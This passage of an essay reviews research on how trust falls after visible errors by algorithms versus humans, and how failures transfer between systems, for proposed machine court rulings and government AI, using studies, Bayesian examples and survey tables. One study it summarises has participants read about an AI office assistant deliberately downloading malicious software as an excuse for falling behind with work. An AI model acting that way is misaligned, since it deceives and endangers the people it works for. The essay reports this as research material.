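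Other recent work points the same way, though it does not test visible mistakes directly. In a preregistered experiment, Antoniou (2025, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*) asked participants to judge whether answers to economic questions were correct, and found no bias against answers attributed to AI chatbots. *The guarded engagement loop* (2026) argues that chatbot users have more options than users of older forecasting tools, because they can change how they use the system instead of giving it up. A litigant does not have this option, because a ruling is binding.

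### Why would a machine's mistake count for more?

A common explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* discusses this belief, which some researchers call the "perfect automation schema". In the larger airline study, participants who had seen neither forecaster expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They were just as unrealistic about themselves, expecting 17 and getting about 2. Participants who had seen both forecasters expected about half as many correct rankings from each, 16 from the model and 9 from themselves. On this measure, expectations of the model fell further only because they started higher.

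A related theory is that people like the human's unpredictability. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti found that people will risk a very bad forecast for a better chance of a very good one. This could explain why someone prefers an erratic judge who might get their case exactly right to a machine that is usually close. But the theory fits the airline study poorly, because participants thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, even after seeing it err.

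In *How do people react to AI failure?*, Jones-Jang and Park (2023) asked some of their 541 American participants to imagine suing a person who had stolen their life savings of $500,000, and losing the case before either twelve human jurors or an "AI Robot jury". Others read about a patient who died after surgery by a human or robot doctor. Across both stories, participants gave the human's decision an average fairness rating of 2.72 out of 5 and the AI's 2.28. They also thought the AI had performed less consistently, which accounted for 0.10 points of the 0.44-point gap. Jones-Jang and Park interpret this as disappointment with a machine that people had expected to be consistent, but concede that participants could hardly judge consistency from a single story.

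Their second experiment, with 599 people, was more direct. Participants imagined losing a lawsuit or being turned down for a job after expecting either a 97% or a 50% chance of success. At 50%, they rated the human and the AI about equally fair. At 97%, they rated the AI much lower, while the human's rating hardly changed. Jones-Jang and Park describe this as a violated expectation of perfect performance. However, the percentages described the participant's prospects rather than the machine's reliability. Someone who loses a nearly certain case has good reason to think the decision was wrong, so the result suggests that people forgive an apparent mistake more readily when a human makes it. Litigants convinced that they are right may react the same way.

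#### Can a machine learn from its mistakes?

People may also forgive a human because they expect the human to improve. Participants in the 2015 studies thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Berger and colleagues tested whether this belief matters by giving some participants an adviser that visibly improved. Its error fell from 12% in the first practice round to about 4.5% in the last. The other adviser's error stayed around 5.5% before also finishing at 4.5%.

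The improving software had the worse record overall, but participants moved 64% of the way towards its advice, compared with 40% for the software that didn't improve. Its slightly better accuracy in the later rounds doesn't seem to explain this, because improvement didn't increase reliance on the human expert, which was 55% with improvement and 64% without it. The contrast between the software and the expert was statistically significant, which supports the idea that people doubt a machine's ability to learn until they see it learn.

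A court could use this result by publishing how its software's error rate falls from one version to the next. Measuring the error rate on live cases would mean giving the first litigants worse rulings. Testing each version on old cases would avoid this, if the court knew the right answers.

#### Control and betrayal

People tend to blame someone less for a bad result they couldn't control. Jones-Jang and Park found that participants thought the AI had less control over the outcome than the human, and this made them slightly more lenient towards it. But the effect was only 0.03 points on a five-point scale, far too small to offset the rest of the gap. People may also shift the blame to the programmers or the organisation that installed the machine, which would be little help to a court.

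Giving people some control over the machine's output makes a much larger difference. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, reports an experiment in which 288 people predicted pupils' scores on a maths test. The researchers told them that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they could not change its predictions, but 76% did when they could adjust each one by up to ten percentiles. Those who chose the adjustable model changed its predictions by less than five percentiles on average. In a later experiment, being able to adjust the predictions kept people from losing confidence in the model after it erred.

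In a hybrid decision, only the judge, not the parties, would have this kind of control. The finding is therefore a reason to expect judges to keep using a flawed tool, but it is weaker evidence about whether people would accept its rulings.

People dislike losing money through a breach of trust more than through bad luck, which favours machines over human advisers. In *Till Tech Do Us Part*, Kormylo and colleagues set up an experimental financial market in which a human adviser and an algorithmic one posed the same risk of betrayal. Fear of betrayal made participants less willing to delegate to the human expert, which cut their earnings by 20%. They showed no such fear of the algorithm.

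This could be one way distrust of judges makes machine rulings more acceptable. A litigant who suspects a judge of taking bribes may see the judge's wrong ruling as a betrayal but a machine's as a malfunction. The advantage lasts only while people believe that nobody has rigged the machine, and they may be unable to tell. Jones and colleagues had instructed the adviser that was always wrong to mislead students, but the students who talked to it rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations.

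#### Mistakes that a person wouldn't make

An AI system can fail at tasks any adult finds easy and succeed at tasks few people can do. Raphael Raux of Harvard and Bnaya Dreyfuss propose that people judge AI by human standards of difficulty. According to their paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?*, people infer too much from an AI's failures on tasks that are easy for humans. A person who cannot do simple arithmetic probably cannot do algebra, but the same inference may be wrong for a machine. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, users lost more trust after answers that looked less like what a human would say, even when those answers were no less informative.

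On this account, a court machine that confused the plaintiff with the defendant would damage trust more than one that misread a difficult statute. Anthis and colleagues also expected failures at easy tasks to do more damage, but did not find this in people's behaviour. Participants offered an average of 23 cents for the tool when it had failed at simple diagrams and 25 cents when it had failed at complex ones, and the difference was not significant. Failures at simple diagrams did lower participants' separate ratings of how useful they expected AI to be. The researchers suggest that the errors followed an obvious pattern, so people could easily learn when the tool would fail. If so, predictable mistakes may harm trust less than baffling ones.

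### When a sharper fall in trust is reasonable

Losing trust in a machine faster than in a human is not necessarily a bias. Suppose people think that a machine judge is probably excellent but may be defective. They see a 90% chance that it gets 1% of cases wrong, and a 10% chance that it gets 30% wrong. They expect less of a human judge, with a 90% chance of a 10% error rate and a 10% chance of a 30% error rate. Before they have seen any rulings, the expected error rates are:

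- Machine: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%
- Human: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%

Now suppose each gets its first case wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, gives more weight to whichever possibility made the error more likely. The probability that the machine is excellent and errs is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the probability that it is defective and errs is 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03. The chance that the machine is defective therefore rises from 10% to 0.03 ÷ 0.039, or about 77%, and its expected error rate increases to about 23%.

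The human judge's mistake is less surprising, because even good judges make some. The chance that this is one of the worse judges rises only from 10% to 25% (0.03 ÷ 0.12), and the expected error rate rises from 12% to 15%. Someone who trusted the machine more than the judge before the two mistakes should now trust the judge more.

The better people expect a machine to be, the more a single mistake counts against it. If they thought an excellent machine errs only once in a thousand cases, the same mistake would raise its expected error rate from 3% to 29%. Progress in AI could therefore make the public less forgiving of each mistake, with good reason. The example also leaves out the concern that a faulty program will probably repeat its mistake in every similar case, whereas a judge's slip may happen only once.

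None of this excuses the participants who saw the model's better record, because people in the example have seen only one ruling from each decider. If they watched 20 cases in which the machine erred once and the human twice, the machine would have the better record.

| What people have seen | Expected error rate, machine | Expected error rate, human |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9% | 12% |
| One case, which both got wrong | 23% | 15% |
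| 20 cases, with one error by the machine and two by the human | 1.1% | 10.2% |

A defective machine would almost never get 19 cases out of 20 right, so the long record practically rules out the worst explanation of the error. Participants in the 2015 studies who saw both forecasters watched 10 or 15 comparisons, and most saw the model do better. To prefer the human after that, they had to treat the human's poor results as bad luck and the model's smaller errors as signs of a defect. Long experience with a particular forecaster might justify this, but people also avoided the model when the alternative was a stranger. The beliefs they reported didn't justify the choice either, since on average they were about as confident in the model as in the human.

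### When nobody can tell that a ruling is wrong

In forecasting experiments, participants see the true number of calls or the student's real percentile, and can compare both forecasts with it. Court rulings seldom allow such a comparison. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have fled or committed a crime. No measurement can show that fifteen years was the wrong sentence for manslaughter. An appeal court can overturn a ruling, but its decision is a second opinion and may also be mistaken. Sport is unusual among the places where machines might rule, because spectators can often check a referee's decision on a replay.

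Some mistakes do become visible, such as a benefit that software miscalculated or a conviction that DNA evidence overturns. In bail cases, nearly all the visible mistakes are releases, because the public learns when a released defendant commits a crime but not when a court jails someone who would have been harmless. An authority that wanted to protect its machine's reputation could set it to release fewer people, which would produce fewer scandals and possibly more injustice.

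In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues repeated the first with 128 students but did not tell them whether the adviser had been right. In the last conversation, the adviser with a perfect record persuaded 90% of students and the one that had been wrong every time persuaded 89%. A third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random. For the last question, the adviser argued against the answer that each student had got right with the most confidence. With feedback, an adviser that had always been right talked 67% of students out of the correct answer, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a significant difference.

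Even without feedback, students had some ability to tell right advice from wrong. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, which concerned questions they felt sure about, the adviser persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Litigants may similarly notice when a machhas misstated the facts of their own lives, but few could detect a mistake about the law. A system's errors might also be harder to notice if it discusses its ruling with litigants than if it only announces the result. In the third experiment, an adviser that argued its case persuaded 42% of students to accept a wrong answer, compared with 17% for one that only stated it.

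Algorithm aversion may therefore be a smaller obstacle to machine rulings than the forecasting studies imply. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. But trust that survives only because nobody can check the rulings is not evidence that they are right, and it could disappear for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Someone who loses a case they were sure of winning will see a mistake whether or not there was one, and the lawsuit experiment suggests that they will blame a machine more than a jury.

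## Does one machine's failure discredit other machines and the institution behind them?

A machine that makes a visible mistake often loses trust faster than a person would. The distrust may also spread to unrelated systems. If one agency's software wrongly accuses people of fraud, the public may expect a court's new software to fail before the court installs it. The agency may lose trust as well, which would defeat the purpose for any authority that adopted machine rulings to regain trust.

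### From one algorithm to the next

In 2016 Arkansas used an algorithm to recalculate how many hours of home care its disabled residents would get. It cut the allowance of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. Longoni, Cian and Kyung, in *Algorithmic Transference*, gave 205 Americans a news article about the case. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm (or another person, for the second group) doing the same job in Kentucky was to get the calculations wrong. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

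Algorithmic transference is the tendency to generalise one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than one person's failure to other people. Longoni and colleagues tested it in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. Most of the studies concerned American welfare benefits. Participants generalised an algorithm's failure more than a person's by about half a point to a full point. The gap was also half a point among 202 people who worked or had trained in technology, so ignorance of computers does not seem to explain it.

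The researchers attribute this to a belief that algorithms are much alike while people vary. To give everyone the same starting point, one study first told its 502 participants that between 35% and 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate. Participants then read about a failure in Michigan and rated how similar the algorithms, or the people, who do such work are to one another. Algorithms scored 5.60 for similarity and people 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for 0.48 points of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure. Participants' scores on a 16-question test about AI made no difference to the gap.

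Two further experiments removed the gap. In one, some participants read that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common. In the other, some read that the second state's algorithm would only assist a person, who would make the final decision.

| What participants read about the second state | Expected failure, algorithm | Expected failure, person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how similar the deciders are | 5.28 | 4.39 |
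| The deciders have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| The algorithm or person decides alone | 5.39 | 4.60 |
| The algorithm assists a person who decides | 4.30 | – |

The gap also depended on people's discomfort with new technology. It was significant only among those who scored above 3.17 out of 5 for discomfort, a little below the average of 3.41.

After one machine fails, a court could reassure the public that its other machines come from different contractors or that humans review their rulings, but both reassurances can mislead. Systems from different contractors may share a flaw. Human reviewers often miss a machine's errors, so involving them may protect the machine's reputation without making its rulings more accurate.

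Because every participant in the experiments read about a failure, it is hard to tell how much of the gap the news created and how much was there already. The result for different contractors is evidence against a general dislike of algorithms, because people with such a dislike should still have expected the second algorithm to fail. But those participants read something close to an instruction not to generalise. Participants may also have dismissed the human failure as a freak event, because one person rarely calculates benefits for a whole state.

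Participants generalised less when the article blamed a company. In one of the studies, expected failure was 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. People mostly assumed that humans had caused the brand's mistake. News reports that name the supplier, instead of just saying "an algorithm", might therefore discredit other systems less.

### Do later experiments agree?

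Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, included the missing comparison group, although they studied misconduct instead of error. Participants read about an office assistant, either human or AI, who deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with work. Others read about an assistant who downloaded ordinary software and followed procedure. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how likely assistants of that kind were to behave immorally. A second experiment named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs or humans in general.

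| Group that participants rated | After normal conduct | After misconduct | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

The first experiment, with 720 participants, found no significant difference between chatbots and human assistants. The second, with 684 participants, found a large difference, because one human's misconduct did not change people's opinion of humanity.

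The first experiment is the better guide for courts because the alternative to a machine judge is a human judge, and judges are a narrow profession, like personal assistants. One judge who takes bribes may well discredit other judges about as much as one faulty court program discredits other court programs. The second experiment points to a different disadvantage for machines. A shop's misbehaving chatbot might make people suspicious of a court's software because both are AI, whereas a dishonest shop assistant does not make them suspicious of judges.

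Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report four more experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, and in all of them people generalised more from an AI's errors than from comparable human errors. Unlike Longoni and colleagues, they explain this by people's apparent belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. If they are right, an authority should show that developers have learned from the failure, whereas Longoni and colleagues' account implies that it should say how its system differs from the one that failed. The call-centre experiment, in which people relied more on software that visibly improved, gives some support to showing that developers have learned, though it concerned only the software that had erred.

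### When is it reasonable to generalise?

Longoni and colleagues call the public's reaction an overgeneralisation, because American agencies buy their systems from various contractors or build their own. Whether they are right depends on what the systems have in common.

The case for generalising from one machine's failure is strongest when every court uses the same model. Suppose that 2,000 cases a year depend on a rule about irregular income, and that each judge independently has a 10% chance of misreading it. About 200 cases will come out wrong. If a single model decides them all and also has a 10% chance of misreading the rule, either none of the cases will be wrong or all 2,000 will. The expected number of errors is 200 either way. But if one judge's ruling turns out to be wrong, litigants who appeared before other judges still face a risk of about 10%, whereas if one of the model's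 rulings turns out to be wrong, every other litigant has reason to assume that the model got their case wrong too.

One judge's mistake is some evidence about other judges, because they attend similar law schools, follow the same precedents and may share the same prejudices. Judges and machines differ in how strong that evidence is.

A repeated error is also easier to repair. Once somebody finds the model's mistake, the court knows which 2,000 rulings to reopen, whereas finding 200 scattered mistakes by judges would mean reviewing every case. This helps litigants only if the court keeps good records and is willing to admit the error.

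#### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using several models would help if they made different mistakes. If fifteen models erred independently and each was right 75% of the time, the majority would be right on about 98% of questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether real models err independently, using multiple-choice questions that hundreds of models had already answered. On one set of about 14,000 questions, they compared every pair among 71 models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models and more answer choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

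Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. So as models improve, they will fail less often, but it may become more reasonable to draw conclusions about one model from another's failure.

People who took the same test would also agree on wrong answers more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. And the figures cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they don't measure how often that happens.

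Different models can also share a general weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions without internet access. On the multiple-choice questions, the best model answered 90.5% correctly and the worst 57.7%. When the models had to write their own answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. A wrong answer from one model would therefore have been a fair reason to doubt the others, even if they did not all fail on the same questions.

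Appeals from one machine to another are less useful when the machines share errors. Suppose that a machine gets 10% of cases wrong and a losing party can appeal to a second machine with the same error rate. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1). If the second machine is a copy of the first, both will be wrong in 10%, and the appeal will correct nothing. Real pairs of models probably fall in between. Kim and colleagues found that when one model marks another's answers, it overrates models weaker than itself because it accepts the mistakes they share. A court that used one AI system to check another could have the same problem.

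Shared errors can also shut a person out everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have received no interviews (0.75 to the power of 20). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% received none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the figure does not measure error alone. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* describes a 2023 analysis of computer vision, speech and language systems that also found patterns of failure that testing one model at a time would miss.

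So the public is sometimes right to distrust one machine because another failed. Someone who hears that one company's chatbot invented a statute has good reason to worry about a court that uses another company's chatbot. In the Colombian test, only about half of the legal rules that models cited were correct. That news gives little reason to distrust a simple program that adds up benefits, which works very differently from a chatbot. The participants who moved from Arkansas's care algorithm to Kentucky's did not know whether the two had anything in common, so some extra suspicion was reasonable.

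### What does a failure cost the institution?

Longoni and colleagues also studied trust in a public body. They told 200 participants that either an algorithm or a person working for a county police department had failed at monitoring and preventing child abuse. Participants then rated how much they would trust the Rhode Island police if that department used an algorithm or a person for the same work. Trust was 2.52 out of 7 with the algorithm and 4.02 with the person.

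This was the largest effect in the research, but the failure may not have caused most of it. Participants read in the question that the Rhode Island police used an algorithm, and many people may dislike this whatever happened elsewhere. The researchers attribute only 0.36 points of the effect to participants' expectation that the second algorithm would fail.

People may also stop using a service. When 201 parents and expectant parents read about mistakes in a family benefits programme, those who read about an algorithm's mistakes said they would be less likely than the others to apply for the benefit in their own state, even if they needed it. The difference was about one point on a seven-point scale. The equivalent in a court would be a tenant who has a good claim but never files it, and who would not appear in any count of wrong rulings.

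#### Naming the risks

A machine may reduce trust in an institution before anyone discovers a specific mistake. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* that handing a task to AI creates three problems of control. Citizens and officials may be unable to understand its decisions, challenge them, or manage without it once human expertise has gone. The researchers predict "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains encourage governments to use more AI until these problems become obvious.

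They tested this with a factorial survey in which 1,198 people in Britain each read descriptions of work on tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. In some descriptions humans did the work, and in others AI did it faster and more consistently. The rest listed the same benefits of AI along with one of the three problems. After each description, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they trusted the government and how far they felt they were losing control over its decisions.

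| Description | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Humans do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, with its benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, and the state can't manage without it | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, and its decisions are hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, and nobody understands its decisions | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Describing only the benefits raised trust by half a point, so a machine can improve an institution's standing. Even then, people felt less in control. Mentioning any of the three problems more than reversed the gain in trust and increased the feeling of lost control by well over a point. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

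The pattern was similar in the bail case, which is the closest to a court. Trust rose by 0.38 points when the AI had only benefits and fell by 0.41 to 0.57 points when it also had one of the problems. In the welfare case, trust fell less, and only the drop for decisions that nobody understands was statistically significant.

However, the descriptions were strongly worded, which probably exaggerated the effects. One called the tax office a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Besides structural risks, some described actual failures, such as systematic errors in self-employed people's tax returns that nobody had the expertise to trace. This means the experiment cannot separate the effect of a risk from the effect of a mistake. The description of human bail decisions also made the AI's benefits look better by portraying judges as tired, biased and inconsistent.

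Wuttke and colleagues show that people dislike unaccountable AI, but not how much of that dislike is about AI rather than the lack of accountability. Their most important omission is a comparison with human officials who gave no reasons, ignored appeals and could not be replaced. Such officials might have lost just as much trust.

The results are still a warning for an authority that already lacks trust, because it would have to persuade people that they could understand and challenge the machine's rulings, and they may not believe it. The closer the connection between machine and government, the harder it presumably is to blame a supplier when something goes wrong. Albania's government made that connection about as close as it can be when it gave an AI system the title of minister.

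### Was the algorithm at fault, or the officials?

Participants in experiments learn in a sentence or two that an algorithm failed, but in the best-known public failures, software and officials both contributed, in proportions that varied from case to case.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. It spread the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and demanded repayment from people who seemed to have earned too much while on benefits. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, the scheme would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 with no income.

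The software did this arithmetic correctly. Officials chose the averaging method, removed most of the human checks and left recipients to prove they owed nothing. They went ahead despite internal legal advice that the method had no basis in law. Because the rule itself was wrong, a more accurate algorithm would not have helped, and clerks with calculators would have produced the same false debts more slowly.

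In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. A risk model trained on past cases selected applications for closer checks and counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. That was a fault in the model, although officials had chosen to include nationality. Officials were also responsible for the repayment demands that followed, which often claimed back a family's entire benefit over a small paperwork error. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until 2019, so human judges failed these parents too.

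When the United Kingdom cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator set grades with a statistical model that combined teachers' rankings of their pupils with each school's past results. Nearly 40% of A-level grades came out lower than teachers had predicted. A strong pupil at a school with weak past results could lose a grade for reasons unrelated to their own work. Grades in small classes relied more on teachers' predictions, which tended to help private schools. These were faults in the model's design, but ministers had asked the regulator to keep grades in line with earlier years, and any method that did so would have had to give many pupils lower grades than their teachers predicted.

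It is easier to say what went wrong in these cases than how much each one reduced trust. The British government dropped the model's grades within days, the Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, and Australia repaid hundreds of millions of dollars. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, cite the British case as an example of how quickly negative opinion can erode confidence in a government's use of AI. But protests and resignations are signs of anger, and people can be furious about one decision without changing their view of the institution or of other algorithms.

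Ordinary opinion polls from before and after each scandal could not isolate its effect on trust, because the exam grades, the Dutch resignation and the Australian repayments all came during the pandemic, which affected trust in governments for many other reasons. Convincing evidence would require researchers to survey the same people over time and compare those who had heard about the scandal with similar people who had not. They would also need to ask separately about the software, the agency, the government and other public algorithms.

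Those separate questions matter because officials have an interest in where the blame falls. Two weeks after the exam results, Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The experiments on transference suggest that if the public accepts this explanation, people will become more suspicious of other public software, including systems that work well. But the officials who set the algorithm's aims may keep their authority and choose the aims of the next one.

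## Do people and countries with low trust respond differently?

When Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm" for the exam grades, he invited people to judge the software separately from the government. The substitution hypothesis, that distrust of officials makes machine rulings more acceptable, depends on people judging the two separately, while the spillover hypothesis assumes they don't.

Researchers can use surveys to test these predictions, either by asking the same people about their government and about its use of AI, or by comparing countries where most people trust the authorities with countries where few do. The results within countries favour spillover, but the differences between countries are much harder to interpret.

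### Distrustful people expect less of government AI

In 2025 the OECD asked people in its member countries how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six things: better-tailored services, lower costs, protection of personal information, human oversight of critical decisions, openness about where they use AI, and fair, unbiased treatment. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 35% of people were confident about none of the six and 22% about five or six. More people were confident of better services (43%) and lower costs (42%) than of fair treatment (35%) or openness (34%).

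People who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI. The OECD also compared people within the same country using a regression, which estimates the separate contribution of each characteristic. Trust in the national government and the civil service still predicted more optimism after the regression accounted for age, education, knowledge of AI and many other opinions about government. Those other opinions are a large part of trust, so the regression probably understates the difference in optimism between trusting and distrustful people.

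Spillover predicts this pattern, but the wording of the question almost guarantees it. Someone who thinks government agencies are incompetent or dishonest has little reason to feel confident that they will protect personal information, with or without AI, so the answers partly measure trust in government a second time. Another result points to the same problem. People who expected their country to cut greenhouse gas emissions were confident about 0.39 more of the six AI outcomes than similar people who did not. Emissions have nothing to do with software, so general optimism about government, or a habit of giving positive answers, probably explains some of the link.

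AI seems to make people more doubtful. Across the OECD, 52% thought it likely that a public agency would use their data only for legitimate purposes, but only 32% were confident that agencies using AI would protect personal information from misuse. The two questions differ, since an honest agency can still suffer a data breach, but a 20-point difference is large.

People in the survey who felt they might face discrimination were also slightly less confident in government AI. Of this group, 40% were confident about none of the six outcomes, compared with 35% of everyone. But in Bigman and colleagues' hospital experiments, news of racial inequality made Black participants much more favourable to an algorithm. Those participants were choosing between an algorithm and a doctor, whereas the OECD's question offered no human alternative. Both results could hold if people who expect discrimination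 have little confidence in a government's AI but even less in its officials.

### Trust in government in Britain and Japan

Pickering and colleagues asked about support for AI in public administration without mentioning confidence in the government, which makes their question a better test. They analysed answers from 987 people in the United Kingdom and 2,157 in Japan, surveyed in November 2024. Participants rated their support for AI performing "simple routine tasks" and "complex tasks" from 1 to 5, and their trust in government from 1 to 7.

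The table shows how much more support the regressions predict from someone with the highest possible trust in government than from someone with the lowest. The first estimate adjusts for age, sex, education, political views, willingness to take risks and trust in other people. The second also adjusts for whether people fear AI, think it beneficial and feel they know how it can help them.

| Country and task | Average support | Difference due to trust | Difference after AI attitudes |
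|---|---|---|---|
| UK, routine | 2.72 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| UK, complex | 2.23 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Japan, routine | 3.08 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Japan, complex | 2.75 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

In all four rows, people who distrusted the government were less supportive of its AI, as spillover predicts. But the rows compare people at opposite ends of the trust scale, and few people are at either end. A more typical difference in trust, of one standard deviation, is associated with a difference of only 0.1 to 0.2 points in support.

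Controlling for attitudes to AI removes more than half of the British difference and about a third of the Japanese one. Trusting the government might lead people to think that AI is beneficial, in which case the larger, unadjusted estimates are right. Or some people might be positive about both government and technology, in which case the smaller, adjusted ones are. A survey taken at a single moment cannot distinguish between these explanations. After the adjustment, the link for complex tasks in Britain is no longer statistically significant, so Pickering and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that trust in government consistently predicts acceptance. Belief in AI's benefits was four to seven times as strongly linked to support as trust in government was.

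Japanese respondents trusted their government more than British respondents did (3.35 against 2.84) and were more supportive of its AI, but their higher trust can't be the main reason for their higher support. If trust had the same effect between countries as it does within them, the extra half-point would raise Japanese support for routine tasks by 0.04 to 0.07 points, while the actual difference is 0.36.

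The regressions fit a straight line through the answers, so they could miss a small group of very distrustful people who would welcome a machine. The published results also don't show whether distrust has a different effect when the official is a judge.

### Trust in judges and in court AI

Fine and Marsh (2024) surveyed 150 people online for *Judicial leadership matters (yet again)*, and at least one of them belonged to that distrustful group. This participant wrote that they "would trust the AI more than any judge in America" if it could interpret the law for itself. Another said they would rather face a judge if they were a criminal, because they might be able to appeal to the judge's humanity.

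Most participants had little trust in court AI. They read about judges using AI tools to help with bail, sentencing and writing legal decisions, and rated their trust in each use from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 2.24 for sentence length, 2.48 for bail, and 2.66 for the fines and fees that go with a sentence. Because the AI was helping judges in these cases, trust in machines deciding alone might have been even lower.

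In their survey on "judge and public trust", Fine and Marsh asked participants how much they believed judges trusted AI. They did not ask whether participants trusted judges, so the survey is less relevant to the two hypotheses than it seems. Each additional point of belief that judges trusted AI was associated with 0.29 points more trust in court AI, but this belief explained only 4.5% of the variation in trust. The calculation also treated each person's five answers as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

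Fine and Marsh interpret the link as a sign that judges can influence the public. If they are right, a discredited judiciary's endorsement of AI would presumably carry less weight. But the link may also arise because people assume that others think as they do, so those who already trust AI expect judges to trust it too.

A national poll comes closer to covering both subjects. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), an American organisation that supports state courts, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in November 2025. NCSC's *State of the State Courts* (2025) reports that 62% had a great deal of or some confidence in their state courts. This is well above Gallup's figures for the American judicial system, partly because NCSC's figure counts "some" confidence and leaves out the federal courts. Even so, only 44% thought state courts provide equal justice to all, down from 62% in 2014.

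The same voters were more likely to think that AI would hurt state courts (51%) than help them (31%), according to 2Civility's *NCSC Survey Finds Public Trust in State Courts Remains Strong*, an article from a body that promotes professionalism among Illinois lawyers. If disillusion with human justice made people look to machines, these voters might have been hopeful about AI in courts. But the two answers offered were not exact opposites, and a voter could reasonably have agreed with both. The positive one was about speed and efficiency, while the negative one combined mistakes that judges and staff don't catch with a loss of trust in court decisions.

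These national totals cannot show whether the people who distrust the courts are the ones who hope for more from AI. About 38% of voters expressed little or no confidence in state courts or had no opinion. Anywhere from none to 82% of that group could be among the 31% of voters who expected AI to help. To test the hypotheses, NCSC would need to compare the answers about AI from voters who trust the courts with those from voters who don't.

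The poll is more informative about change over time. A year earlier, NCSC's *State of the State Courts* (2024) had reported growing support for AI and technology in courts. Confidence in state courts barely changed between the two years, from 63% to 62%, so a change in trust cannot explain why opinion turned against AI. NCSC points to news about fake evidence and about invented material in legal briefs and court opinions. A change in the wording of the questions may also have contributed.

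### Do low-trust countries accept AI more?

The link between trust and optimism about government AI mostly disappears when countries are compared. The OECD found that countries with high trust in public institutions were not necessarily more positive about AI than low-trust countries. In Norway and Iceland, but also in Latvia, the Slovak Republic and the United Kingdom, more than 40% of people had no confidence in any of the six outcomes. South Korea and Switzerland were among the most positive.

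Trust in the government to regulate new technologies seems to fit the differences between countries better than general trust does. When the OECD asked how likely the government was to regulate new technologies appropriately, 60% of people in Switzerland and 54% in South Korea thought it likely, compared with 33% in Estonia, 30% in Ireland, 28% in the Slovak Republic and 26% in Latvia. The last four countries were all among the most sceptical about government AI. This opinion was also the best predictor among individuals. People who expected appropriate regulation were confident about 0.75 more of the six outcomes than similar people who didn't. Comparing only the extremes is crude, and some overlap is unsurprising because both questions mention AI. But people may plausibly care more about whether the government can control a powerful technology than about whether they trust it in general.

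Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, found a clearer pattern, with people in less democratic countries accepting AI more, trusting it more and thinking it more trustworthy. They compared each country's average attitudes with its score on a democracy index from 0 to 10, using an online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. The pattern at first looks like evidence for substitution.

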